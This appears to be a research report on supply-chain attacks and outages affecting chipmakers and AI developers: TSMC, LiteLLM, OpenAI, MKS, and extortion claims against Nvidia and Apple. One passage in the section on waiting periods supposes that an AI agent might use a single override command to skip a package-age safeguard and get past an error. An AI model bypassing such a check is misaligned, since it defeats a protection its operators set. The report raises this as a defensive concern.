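Only a few suppliers can access a developer's weights, but thousands write code that the developer's engineers install, and an attacker can hide malware in that code. In 2018 TSMC lost production because a new factory machine arrived with a virus on it. In 2026 attackers put credential-stealing code into several free tools that AI companies rely on.

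### TSMC, 2018

On the evening of 3 August 2018, TSMC's staff made a mistake while installing software for a new machine. The machine contained malicious software that TSMC did not know about. Once staff connected the machine to the company's network, the malicious software spread to computers and manufacturing machines at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. About 80 percent of the affected machines were working again by the afternoon of 5 August and the rest by 6 August (TSMC, 2018), so some were out for up to three days.

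The software was a variant of WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands a ransom. WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 users in over 150 countries the year before, SecurityWeek reported. The infection at TSMC was probably an accident, because WannaCry copies itself to any vulnerable machine it can reach, and Taiwan's Liberty Times reported that TSMC received no ransom demand.

TSMC first expected to lose about 3 percent of the quarter's revenue, or roughly $255 million. A day later it lowered the estimate to 2 percent, about $170 million. It eventually booked a loss of NT$2,596 million, or $85 million, according to its annual report for 2018. The early estimates were closer than they look, because they covered delayed sales that TSMC expected to make up in the next quarter, while the booked loss was a cost. That cost equals about 1 percent of the revenue TSMC had forecast, which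 fits its original warning that gross margin would fall by about one percentage point.

More than a year before the infection, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that WannaCry uses, but not all of TSMC's machines had it. Liberty Times reported that patching a factory machine requires stopping it and getting help from the equipment supplier. The machine earns nothing while it is stopped, and because the supplier has tested it with one version of its software, a change could affect how the machine handles wafers. A factory therefore has good reason to leave old software running and rely on its network to keep viruses out. That defence failed at TSMC when the virus came in with a delivery, and the company's firewalls did not stop it from spreading.

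TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had installed tens of thousands of machines before without such an incident. He said "it is not possible for humans not to make mistakes" and promised an automated check, according to ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018). The annual report describes an automated system that prevents anyone from installing an unprotected machine, which implies that staff had connected the infected one without the usual check. TSMC also tightened its network controls to make it harder for a virus to spread between machines and factories. SEMI has since published security standards for new equipment.

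### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM connects programs to many companies' AI models, so it often runs on a computer that holds keys to several of them. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026). Most users get it from PyPI, the public index of software packages for the Python programming language.

The attack on LiteLLM began with a security tool:

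1. On 19 March, attackers tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the wider campaign back to this.
2. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically as part of preparing its releases. The altered scanner exposed a token that could publish packages under LiteLLM's name.
3. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a bad version of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, and a second one soon afterwards. The date and time come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).
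4. On computers that installed either version, the hidden code collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers.

The attackers could then use stolen publishing tokens to put similar code into more packages. On 27 March, malicious versions of telnyx, another popular package, appeared on PyPI.

LiteLLM said in its notice that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until PyPI blocked them, with more than 119,000 downloads in that time. The longer figure is almost certainly right. PyPI put LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation fetched a bad version.

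Nobody has published a count of the companies affected, though Mercor said there were thousands. The download figure doesn't show how many there were, because one company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations fetched whatever version was newest. The others were mostly safe because their owners had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had set their computers to install only one particular version. LiteLLM's own ready-made server package used pinned versions and was also unaffected.

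The malicious code in LiteLLM was discovered partly by luck. Callum McMahon, who worked at the research company FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for the coding tool Cursor when his computer ran out of memory. He had never installed LiteLLM himself. *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the plugin fetched it automatically as a dependency, and that his team used Anthropic's Claude Code to help find the cause. The first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload. If the code had used less memory, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

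Someone also tried to drown out the warnings. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes hundreds of bots posting in the public discussion of the problem. The LiteLLM owner's account then closed the discussion, which FutureSearch took as a sign that the attackers controlled the account.

#### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Mercor has confirmed that the malicious code affected it, but not what happened next. The likely sequence is that one of its computers downloaded a bad version, the code sent Mercor's credentials to the attackers, and someone used those credentials to copy the files that Lapsus$ later advertised.

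If so, the harm passed from Trivy to LiteLLM, then to Mercor, and then to Mercor's customers. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had kept LiteLLM off all their own computers, they would still have had to ask what Mercor had lost.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. It also adopted a PyPI feature that replaces long-lasting publishing tokens with short-lived ones and lets users check whether a release came through the project's normal process. Seven months later, attackers used that process to publish another malicious version.

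The cause was a master key to LiteLLM's internal system for running AI agents, which someone at the company had accidentally published in a file in May. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. Jensen and Wang (2026) describe what followed in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a token belonging to the owner of all of LiteLLM's code. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one gave full owner permissions. The attacker used it to collect two engineers' tokens, pointed the release process at malicious code, and used one token to request the release and another to approve it.

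Normally, a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office has to approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to publish more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch the rule off anyway, though that would have been more conspicuous.

The malicious version went up at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and PyPI stopped offering it by 13:23. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be run with stolen Amazon logins. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this version. The October attacker remains unidentified, though Martin reports that Australian police had charged two alleged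 members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March campaign.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI reported two incidents of this kind in the spring of 2026. Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, though it hired an outside company to help investigate each incident.

The first involved Axios, a free library that programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that this process signed the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and had access to the signing certificate, which, like MSI's keys, marks software as genuine. OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the process's steps that the attackers probably had not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had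 accessed user data or altered its software.

OpenAI blamed its own settings, which let the process fetch whatever version a movable label pointed to and set no minimum age for new packages. Other companies also ran the malicious version. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

In May, malicious code in TanStack, a set of free web-programming libraries, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees had access to, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers had copied the certificates, but it replaced them all. It found no misuse of the stolen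 credentials and no evidence of harm to user data, production systems or intellectual property.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun setting its computers, in stages, to reject very new packages. The two affected devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

Replacing the certificates was far easier for OpenAI than replacing the Boot Guard keys would have been for MSI. Apple could block new apps that used an old certificate, and users could install an update. OpenAI still waited about a month each time before cancelling the old Mac certificate, because cancelling it immediately could have stopped people from opening genuine apps. Mac users had to update by 8 May and again by 12 June.

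The TanStack attack was part of a larger campaign that affected more than 170 packages on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. The campaign also put malicious code into the Python package that the AI developer Mistral offers its customers, so an AI developer can pass on malicious code as well as receive it. LiteLLM reported that it was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of using the package.

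### How the two routes compare

| | New machine at TSMC, 2018 | LiteLLM update, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Spread through factories after one connection; recovery took up to three days | More than 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours |
| Victims at once | One company, plus customers waiting for chips | Thousands of companies, by Mercor's account |
| Main harm | Stopped machines | Stolen credentials, with later thefts possible |
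| Who could have checked | The equipment maker before delivery; TSMC before connecting the machine | LiteLLM, PyPI and outside researchers; each user before installing |
| Cost of a check | A scan of each new machine | A review of every update, or a delay in using it |

TSMC's check was easier because WannaCry was more than a year old in August 2018, and an up-to-date virus scanner should have recognised it. The code in LiteLLM was new, so a scanner that looks only for known viruses could easily have missed it.

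In March, the attackers changed LiteLLM's package on PyPI but not its public source code, so comparing the two would have exposed the change, but reading the source code alone would not. Checking whether the release had come through LiteLLM's normal process would also have exposed the attack, if the project had already provided that information. The October version would have passed this check because LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published it.

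LiteLLM has since had its code examined under a programme that the security firm Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. An outside review like this can do part of the checking for every user of the package, but it mainly finds mistakes in the code and would not have cancelled the forgotten key.

### How much of TSMC's remedy an AI developer can use

TSMC could scan every machine because machines arrive slowly. Suppose Alder, the invented AI developer, uses 3,000 outside packages, each updated once a month. That makes 36,000 updates a year, or about 100 a day. In one year, Alder would take in about as many products as TSMC had taken in over its whole history by 2018.

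At an hour per update, Alder would need about 20 full-time reviewers. A rich company could pay them, but an hour is not long to find code an attacker has tried to hide. The October version of LiteLLM contained compiled code, which is much harder to read than source code. AI models could do some of the reading, though attackers can test their code against the same models before releasing it.

A cheaper defence is to wait before installing new versions. PyPI suggests that users set their computers to ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. Even a one-day wait would have kept out both attacks on LiteLLM and the one on telnyx, which lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. Waiting gives others time to find malicious code before Alder installs it, so Alder would not need to recognise the code itself.

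Waiting before installing new releases has drawbacks. If everyone waits, no user's computer will crash on the first day and reveal malicious code, so discovery depends on the researchers who scan new packages. An attacker could also write code that does nothing for a week. Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer, and LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to work out from a published fix how to exploit the flaw. PyPI therefore recommends letting security fixes through early, and two popular update tools do this by default. LiteLLM now gives some organisations private access to fixes for its worst flaws before it publishes them.

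Wei's point about human error also applies to AI developers. TSMC's infection followed a mistake by staff, LiteLLM forgot to cancel a key, and OpenAI had not yet applied a suitable rule to two devices. A waiting period should therefore apply automatically to every computer that installs packages.

This matters more when AI agents install packages. McMahon's plugin fetched LiteLLM without his asking for it, and an agent building a program might fetch dozens of packages in an afternoon. A waiting period set for the whole computer covers an agent's ordinary installations, but PyPI's instructions also show how to override it with a single command, which an agent might use to get past an error. Alder could prevent this by making its agents download everything from an internal store that enforces the wait and that they have no permission to change.

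TSMC's network controls may be the most useful part to copy, since some malicious code will get past any check. The equivalent for an AI developer is to keep valuable credentials away from computers that run newly downloaded code. OpenAI's signing process could download a new version of Axios while it had access to the certificate for its Mac apps, and LiteLLM's experimental agent system had a token that controlled all of the company's code. If Alder signs its apps on a separate machine that downloads nothing, and gives each agent a token for only the code it is working on, a malicious package can steal much less.

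## Supplier outages that stop the customer's work

TSMC had every affected machine running again within three days of the 2018 infection. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company that makes parts for chip-making machines, took weeks to recover from a ransomware attack in February 2023, and the delay affected customers that had reported no attack of their own.

### MKS Instruments, 2023

MKS discovered the attack on 3 February. Manufacturing Dive reported that the attackers had encrypted business and manufacturing systems and might have stolen personal data. MKS said in a filing that it had chosen to suspend work at some sites to contain the damage (quoted in Clarke, 2023, *US$250 million ‘negative impact’ at Applied linked to cyberattack*). A special committee of the board met 21 times in the first three months, according to Board Cybersecurity's *MKS INC 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024).

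The attack disrupted two of the company's three divisions. One makes instruments that control gas and pressure inside chip-making machines, and power supplies for etching. The other makes lasers, precision motion systems and temperature sensors. Both had trouble processing orders, shipping products and servicing customers' equipment. The third division, which sells chemicals and plating equipment, kept working.

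At the end of February MKS expected to lose at least $200 million of the roughly $1 billion in sales it had planned for the quarter. It expected to recoup the vast majority of that loss by the end of June, according to *MKS optimistic on $200M ransomware recovery* (2023), an article in the trade publication Optics.org. By May it had lowered the estimated loss to about $160 million. MarketBeat's *MKS Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) gives the loss for two of the company's three markets, and subtracting those from the total leaves $5 million for the third.

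| Market | Sales missed, January to March | When MKS expected to make them up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making | About $110 million | 75 percent by the end of June, nearly all the rest by the end of September |
| Specialty industrial | About $45 million | About $20 million by the end of June, most of the rest by the end of the year |
| Electronics and packaging | About $5 million | Nearly all by the end of June |
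| Total | About $160 million | About 95 percent |

MKS therefore expected to permanently lose only about $8 million in sales. These were mostly small catalogue orders, such as a lens that a laboratory needs this week and can buy from another company. Manufacturers that have designed their machines around an MKS part usually have to wait.

The next quarter's results fit the forecast. MKS Instruments (2023) reported that chip-market sales rose 42 percent to $440 million, above the top of its expected range. It did not say how much of this came from late orders. If the forecast was right, late orders made up about $82 million, and without the attack chip-market sales would have fallen from about $419 million to $358 million. Weak demand probably made catching up easier, because the factories had spare capacity. In a boom, they would have had to fit in the late orders alongside new ones.

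The attack also had costs that later sales could not recover. MKS spent $11 million on consultants, lawyers and repairs over the two quarters, after subtracting what it got back. Its gross margin fell 3.7 percentage points from the previous quarter in the first quarter, mainly because its factories were underused. On sales of $794 million, that drop equals about $29 million in gross profit, more than three times the sales MKS expected to lose for good.

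### Applied Materials' 3.8 percent

On 16 February 2023 Applied Materials forecast sales of about $6.40 billion, plus or minus $400 million, for the quarter ending in April. The forecast included an estimated loss of $250 million from a "cybersecurity event recently announced by one of our suppliers," which was about 3.8 percent of the $6.65 billion the company would otherwise have forecast.

Applied did not name the supplier. Several analysts said it was MKS, and Applied did not respond when The Record asked for confirmation (*Semiconductor industry giant says ransomware attack on supplier will cost it*). The analysts were almost certainly right, since MKS is a major supplier and had disclosed a ransomware attack ten days earlier. Bloomberg News' *Applied Materials' Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* (2023) reports that MKS also supplied Samsung, TSMC, Intel and ASML, which makes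 it a supplier to much of the industry.

Applied expected to lose more in sales than the $200 million MKS expected to lose across all its customers. A customer can lose more than its supplier because a machine can't ship with a part missing, however cheap the part is. For example, using invented prices, if a $5 million machine lacks a $20,000 pressure controller, the supplier's sales fall by $20,000 that month and the customer's by $5 million.

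Applied avoided most of the expected loss, and its sales for the quarter came to $6.63 billion. In Applied Materials' *Q2 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), its finance chief said the company had "mitigated most of the supplier cybersecurity situation", which helped sales beat expectations. Other parts of the business also caught up with demand that quarter, so the $20 million difference between $6.65 billion and actual sales does not measure what the attack cost Applied. The company did not say how much it had lost permanently or how it had limited the damage.

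### Why the customer could not buy the part elsewhere

MKS Instruments' *Form 10-K* for 2023 names several competitors, including Advanced Energy in power supplies, Inficon in pressure control, and Horiba in gas delivery. But a customer can't necessarily put a competitor's part into a machine it has already designed and tested. A pressure gauge that reads slightly differently could spoil wafers, so the machine's maker has to test the new part, and the chipmaker that buys the machine may want to test it again.

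Some customers impose "copy exact" rules, which require every unit to match the approved one, down to the components inside. MKS told investors that these rules force it to rely on one supplier, or very few, for certain parts. A stoppage at one of those suppliers could therefore stop work at MKS and then at Applied. Applied warned in its annual report that switching suppliers can also cause delays and extra costs.

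The other protection is a stock of parts, but stocks are probably small. MKS ships a large portion of its orders within 90 days of receiving them, so customers normally have little reason to hold many parts. A machine maker with three weeks' supply of a part would lose four weeks of production if its supplier couldn't ship for seven weeks. If the machine maker needed six months to approve a rival's part, switching wouldn't help with that stoppage, though it might help with a later one.

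### Outages at AI developers' suppliers

An AI developer can lose service or training time when a cloud region (a group of data centres that a cloud company runs in one area) fails. A fault in the network that connects the region to users, or in a building's power or cooling, can have the same effect. A late delivery of servers does not interrupt work already running, but it delays the work planned for those servers.

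#### OpenAI, 23 July 2026

From 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time, some users of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API got errors or slow responses. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an unnamed infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system had applied routine work to more network devices than intended and removed routes carrying traffic in and out of a region.

The provider was almost certainly Microsoft. Petri's *Microsoft: West US Azure Outage Was Caused By Network Maintenance Error* reports that an outage in a California region of Microsoft's Azure cloud began at the same minute, and Microsoft's explanation matches OpenAI's. Barua (2026), in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, says the outage lasted nearly five hours and that work entirely inside the region continued. The machines were still working, but requests from outside the region could not reach them.

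OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions about an hour after the trouble started. The provider reversed its change and restored the region's connections by about 11:26 a.m. Its automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in other regions and dropped traffic there. OpenAI did not say what set them off. A sudden rush of returning and redirected requests might trigger such defences, and nobody reported a real attack.

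In December 2024, a failure at a cloud provider's data centre cut off OpenAI's databases, and ChatGPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, about as long as in the later outage. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Blames Cloud Provider For ChatGPT Outage*, OpenAI had no automatic way to switch to a working copy elsewhere. By July 2026 OpenAI could move traffic between regions, but it still planned wider coverage and better automation.

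#### Abilene, early 2026

The clearest case involving training is in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by the cloud company Oracle, in buildings developed by Crusoe. Crusoe is thus OpenAI's fourth party. Tom's Hardware reported that winter weather in early 2026 disrupted the liquid cooling and forced several buildings offline for days. Modern AI servers produce so much heat that they have to shut down when the cooling stops.

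None of the companies has said how much training OpenAI lost. Tom's Hardware reported in another article that only two buildings were running AI work at about that time. Some of the "several" buildings may therefore not have held working servers yet, and the damage may have been smaller than it sounds.

The same failure would cost far more now. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimated in November that the site held the equivalent of about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips and had cost $31.2 billion. If that cost is spread evenly over five years, each day the whole site stands idle wastes about $17 million, which is twice the sales MKS expected to lose permanently. OpenAI might not pay all of it, since Oracle owns the chips and the contract may divide the cost of downtime.

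The outage also strained business relations, though reports differed on whose. Tom's Hardware described strain between Oracle and Crusoe, though both said they were still cooperating well. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* described damage to relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. The cooling failure was at most one of several reasons OpenAI and Oracle later dropped a planned expansion at Abilene. Reports also mentioned financing trouble and delays in getting power, and OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

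#### Outages that no supplier is known to have caused

An outage at an AI developer is not necessarily caused by a supplier. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI had login failures and interrupted conversations for almost three hours. OpenAI (2026) attributed these problems to a configuration change and mentioned no supplier.

On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all had trouble within a few hours of one another. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found that nobody had demonstrated a common cause. Microsoft, Amazon and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incident at the time, and Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" without saying whose infrastructure it was. The timing suggested that something the three services shared had failed, but it may have been a coincidence. Users who couldn't reach one chatbot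 may also have overloaded the others, though no developer has said so.

### Ordinary faults end sooner than attacks

MKS was attacked, while the AI outages with a known cause were all ordinary faults. The cause affects how long customers wait for a part or an answer. When Microsoft's engineers found the bad maintenance change, they could reverse it and expect the network to work. After a ransomware attack, a company first has to find out which systems the attackers reached, then clean or rebuild them before reconnecting anything. MKS deliberately stopped operations at some of its sites, and at the end of February it still expected to need several more weeks to recover.

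Customers may prolong such an outage themselves. Notion disconnected Fireworks after learning of the breach there, even though Fireworks' inference service was still running. An AI developer might also disconnect a cloud host that had attackers in its systems, and would then lose access to the host's machines until the investigation ended.

The outages of 2024 and 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what ransomware at a cloud host would do. A very large cloud company would probably limit the damage better than MKS did, because it runs many regions and an attack on one would not necessarily spread to the others. Smaller hosts and data-centre operators have fewer places to move their customers' work. The attack that stopped some of Foxconn's factories in May 2026 is closer to the MKS case, since Foxconn builds AI servers.

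### What an AI developer can move or make up later

| What fails | What stops | Where the work can go | What the developer can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Service and training in that region | Other regions or clouds with spare machines | Unanswered requests, idle machine time |
| Network service | Traffic between users and working machines | Other routes or regions | Unanswered requests; training inside the region may continue |
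| Power or cooling in a data centre | Everything in the building | Service can move; a large training run mostly can't | Days of computing |
| Delivery of new servers | Planned capacity | Another maker, if it has stock | Use of the servers during the delay |

For an AI developer, an hour of lost service is more like MKS's catalogue orders than its sales to machine makers. Someone who wants help with an email during an outage can ask a competitor's chatbot, and won't ask twice later to make up for the missed request. A developer that charges for each request therefore loses that revenue permanently. Subscriptions reduce the immediate loss because users have already paid for the month, but repeated outages give them a reason to cancel.

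Serving users is also the easiest work to move, provided the developer has paid for spare machines. Suppose Alder, the invented AI developer, serves its users from three equal regions, each 60 percent busy. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90 percent. If each were 80 percent busy, the other two would need to run at 120 percent, so about one request in six would fail. To survive the loss of any one region, Alder has to keep a third of its machines free in normal times, which is expensive when chips are scarce. It can reduce the cost by using those machines for work it can interrupt, such as small experiments.

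A large training run is harder to move. Alder can keep copies of the saved weights and training data elsewhere, but it would also need another cluster of similar size, with suitable chips and fast connections between them, and anyone who owns such a cluster is probably using it. Alder will usually wait for its own cluster to come back and restart from the last saved copy. If it saves every hour, it repeats at most an hour of work, but it also loses the time the cluster was down, so the model is finished later.

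MKS's 95 percent recovery describes a seller, so it does not apply to an AI developer whose work stops because of a supplier's outage. MKS and Applied could ship late and still get paid. Their results don't show what a chipmaker lost when a machine reached its factory a month late, though the loss was probably modest in 2023, when many chipmakers were cutting their spending anyway.

An AI developer waiting for servers is in the same position as a chipmaker held up by a supplier. The developer currently wants all the computing it can get. If a rack arrives a month late, the manufacturer still makes the sale, but the developer has one month less to use the rack before newer chips replace it.

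## Extortion claims against the larger customer and how far to believe them

Extortion groups that steal from a supplier often threaten the supplier's best-known customer, as LockBit did when it listed TSMC after the theft at Kinmax. In late 2026, two groups named Nvidia on their leak sites within 15 days of each other. Nvidia confirmed only that it was looking into a possible incident at a partner.

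### Why a group names the customer

The customer usually has more money than the supplier. A local integrator probably could not have raised the $70 million that LockBit demanded. The customer may also have more to lose, because the stolen drawings are of its product.

Naming a famous company also brings a group publicity. In November 2026 a group called The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on its leak site with little more than the company's logo, stock ticker, revenue and a countdown, and Newsweek still covered it in *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026). Publicity frightens victims, and it probably also helps a group recruit. The Gentlemen sell ransomware as a service. The group provides the software and the leak site, while affiliates do most of the break-ins and share the ransom. Affiliates can choose between groups, and The Gentlemen offer them up to 90 percent of each ransom,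 compared with the typical 70 to 80 percent, according to *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim* (Ferris, 2026).

Naming two companies together can also turn them against each other. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes what appear to be leaked chats in which members of the group planned this. They had stolen files from a British software consultancy and used some of them to attack one of its clients, a company in Turkey. They got into the client's network through a vulnerable VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside, but they discussed announcing that the access had come through the consultancy, to punish it and to encourage the client to take legal action against it. On its leak site, the group eventually credited the consultancy as its "access broker".

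One of the consultancy's files helped the attackers because it described the firm's work for the client, but anyone who relied on the leak site's account would have blamed the wrong weakness. A group that wants to start a quarrel has a reason to lie about how it got in, and the companies may not want to correct the lie publicly.

### Quanta and Apple, 2021

In April 2021 the group REvil demanded $50 million from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer that helps build Apple's laptops and watches. Quanta did not pay. TechCentral reported that on 20 April, the day of an Apple product launch, REvil named Quanta on its leak site and said it had waited for that date. REvil told Apple to buy back the data by 1 May and said it would publish more files every day until then.

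REvil wrote that Quanta "does not care about the data of its customers and employees", according to CRN's *Apple Menaced After REvil Ransomware Attack Against Supplier*. An analyst quoted in Tom's Guide's *Ransomware gang wants Apple to 'buy back' stolen blueprints* thought REvil might be the first group to demand money from a hacked company's customers. It was unclear how much REvil wanted from Apple. Some reports gave $50 million, but that may be the amount it demanded from Quanta.

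REvil published 21 images of what it said was an unreleased MacBook Pro, with an SD card slot, an HDMI port and a MagSafe charger, according to AppleInsider's *Leaked Apple schematics and extortion threats removed from dark web*. Apple released laptops with all three that October, so the images were probably genuine. Quanta acknowledged attacks on "a small number of Quanta servers" and said they had no material impact on its business, but did not say whether the attackers had taken any data.

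The images were gone within a week. Vumetric's *Ransomware gang now warns they will leak new Apple logos, iPad plans* (2021) reports that REvil had privately warned Quanta that it would next leak drawings of a new iPad and new Apple logos. eScan's *New Apple logos and iPad plans are being held for ransom* adds that REvil told Quanta it had hidden the page so that talks could continue. REvil also cut its ransom demand to $20 million and set a new deadline of 7 May.

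REvil made that offer to Quanta, which suggests that it threatened Apple partly to get Quanta to resume negotiating. Nobody has publicly confirmed a payment. A group might take down a page because the victim has paid, because it hopes the victim will, or because it has given up, so the page's disappearance doesn't show how the case ended.

### How a customer confirms a breach and limits it

In June 2024 a hacker known as IntelBroker offered to sell what he said were AMD's source code, firmware, staff and customer databases, and plans for future products. AMD first said it was investigating with law enforcement and an outside hosting company. It then said someone had accessed a limited amount of information on a supplier's website about specifications used to assemble certain AMD products. It expected no material effect on its business.

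AMD confirmed that it had lost information about assembly specifications through a supplier, but it did not confirm the rest of IntelBroker's list. AMD's account is plausible because a contract manufacturer needs assembly specifications, but only AMD and the supplier could check whether "limited" was a fair description of the loss.

In May 2026, the group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken the whole user database of GeForce Now, Nvidia's game-streaming service. Nvidia replied that the problem was confined to the systems of a regional partner in Armenia, according to PC Gamer's *The same group that tried to ransom Rockstar over GTA 6*. Nvidia's own systems were unaffected, but the breach still exposed its customers' data, including some Armenian users' names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, Ferris reports.

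A company can truthfully say that its own systems were not affected even when important secrets have been stolen from its supplier. Alder, the invented developer, lost its grading guide this way, and its security team would have found nothing wrong on its own network. Readers usually want to know what the thief took, which the company's statement doesn't cover.

| Company's wording | What it tells a reader | What it leaves open |
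|---|---|---|
| "No indication" that its systems were affected (Nvidia, 2026) | The company has looked and found no sign of an intruder so far | Copies held by partners; an intruder who left no trace |
| Attacks on "a small number" of servers (Quanta, 2021) | Attackers got in | What was on those servers |
| A limited amount of information (AMD, 2024) | Someone accessed AMD's data | How much is limited, and how sensitive it was |
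| No material impact (Quanta and AMD) | The company expects no large effect on its own business | Harm to customers; secrets whose loss doesn't reduce sales soon |

These statements are still some evidence, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, while an extortion group risks little by exaggerating. Nvidia also confirmed an attack on its network and the theft of proprietary data in 2022, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). That admission makes its denials more believable than those of a company that has never admitted a breach.

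### Two claims against Nvidia, November and December 2026

#### The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on 18 November with a countdown due to end on 28 November. The page read only "DATA INFO – SOON" where stolen files would normally be described. The group posted no samples and did not say what it had taken or when.

The next day Nvidia told BleepingComputer that it was "investigating an incident that may have affected a third-party partner" and had found no indication that its own systems or networks were affected. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at Cybernews, said the group had previously exaggerated its claims, misidentified victims and reused stolen data. He expected that either the data came from another company or the breach was small.

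Mark (2026), in *The Gentlemen may have been targeting companies in Nvidia's supply chain*, noted that in October the group had reportedly listed two companies with links to Nvidia's business, Jentech, which makes components for the chip industry, and FPT Software, whose parent company is an Nvidia partner. Mark acknowledged that nobody had shown a connection. The group claimed more than 1,100 victims, and Nvidia deals with a great many companies, so some overlap is likely by chance.

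On 6 December, eight days after the countdown should have ended, *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) still described the claim as unconfirmed.

#### INC Ransom

INC Ransom listed Nvidia on 3 December, saying it had about 650 gigabytes of files from projects between 2019 and 2026. It gave Nvidia 21 days, until about 24 December. *NVIDIA дали 3 недели на размышления* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the group claims to have parts lists, design files, test material, firmware, contracts and requests for price quotes. The group also claims to have plans for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, plans for expanding data centres, and files from joint projects with Oracle, Meta and other large customers.

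This time INC posted samples: 25 screenshots, some marked as confidential Nvidia material, and more than ten phone numbers that it said belonged to Nvidia executives and staff. Rasa Jurgutytė of Cybernews examined the samples and saw parts lists, manufacturing information and what were probably data-centre configurations. The samples also mentioned Ingrasys, a server maker that supplies Nvidia. She said that if the files are genuine, they could help people attack the supply chain or sell counterfeits, and could increase the physical risk to data centres.

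Nvidia had not specifically addressed INC's claim by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia made its "no indication" statement two weeks before INC's post, so the statement can't be a reply to the claim, although some coverage presents the two together.

### A test for claims

Five questions separate a well-supported claim from a weak one.

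| Question | REvil and Apple, 2021 | The Gentlemen and Nvidia | INC and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirmed what? | Quanta confirmed an attack | Nvidia confirmed an investigation of a possible partner incident | Nobody has confirmed anything |
| Are there samples? | 21 images | None | 25 screenshots |
| Whose systems did they come from? | Quanta's | Unknown | Unknown; a supplier's name appears |
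| How old are they? | About six months ahead of the product | Unknown | The group says 2019 to 2026 |
| What does the company's wording leave open? | What was on the servers | What the partner held | Everything, since Nvidia has not replied |

#### What 25 screenshots can prove

The samples a group posts show only that it has those samples, not everything else it claims to have taken. INC has shown 25 images to support its claim of 650 gigabytes. If its files are about as large on average as the ones Nitrogen claimed to have taken from Foxconn, 650 gigabytes would be more than 900,000 files. A confidentiality mark adds little because anyone can type one. Part numbers would be better evidence, since someone who owns the machine could check them.

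A group's record of past claims also matters. Antipov reports that INC recently claimed to have stolen data from the consultancy Accenture, which then confirmed a limited compromise. One partly confirmed claim is a thin record, but it is better than the one Nazarovas described for The Gentlemen.

#### Whose systems the files came from

A document that names Ingrasys did not necessarily come from Ingrasys, because Nvidia and its server maker would both have a parts list that they had agreed on.

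INC's list as a whole suggests more clearly that the files came from a supplier. It includes firmware for servers' management controllers, test material, requests for quotes and software covered by confidentiality agreements. A company that builds servers needs all of these, and it would know the phone numbers of its contacts at Nvidia. The published descriptions don't mention the circuit designs of Nvidia's chips, which the group would probably have advertised if it had broken into Nvidia itself. This is only an inference from the attacker's own description, and Nvidia designs servers too.

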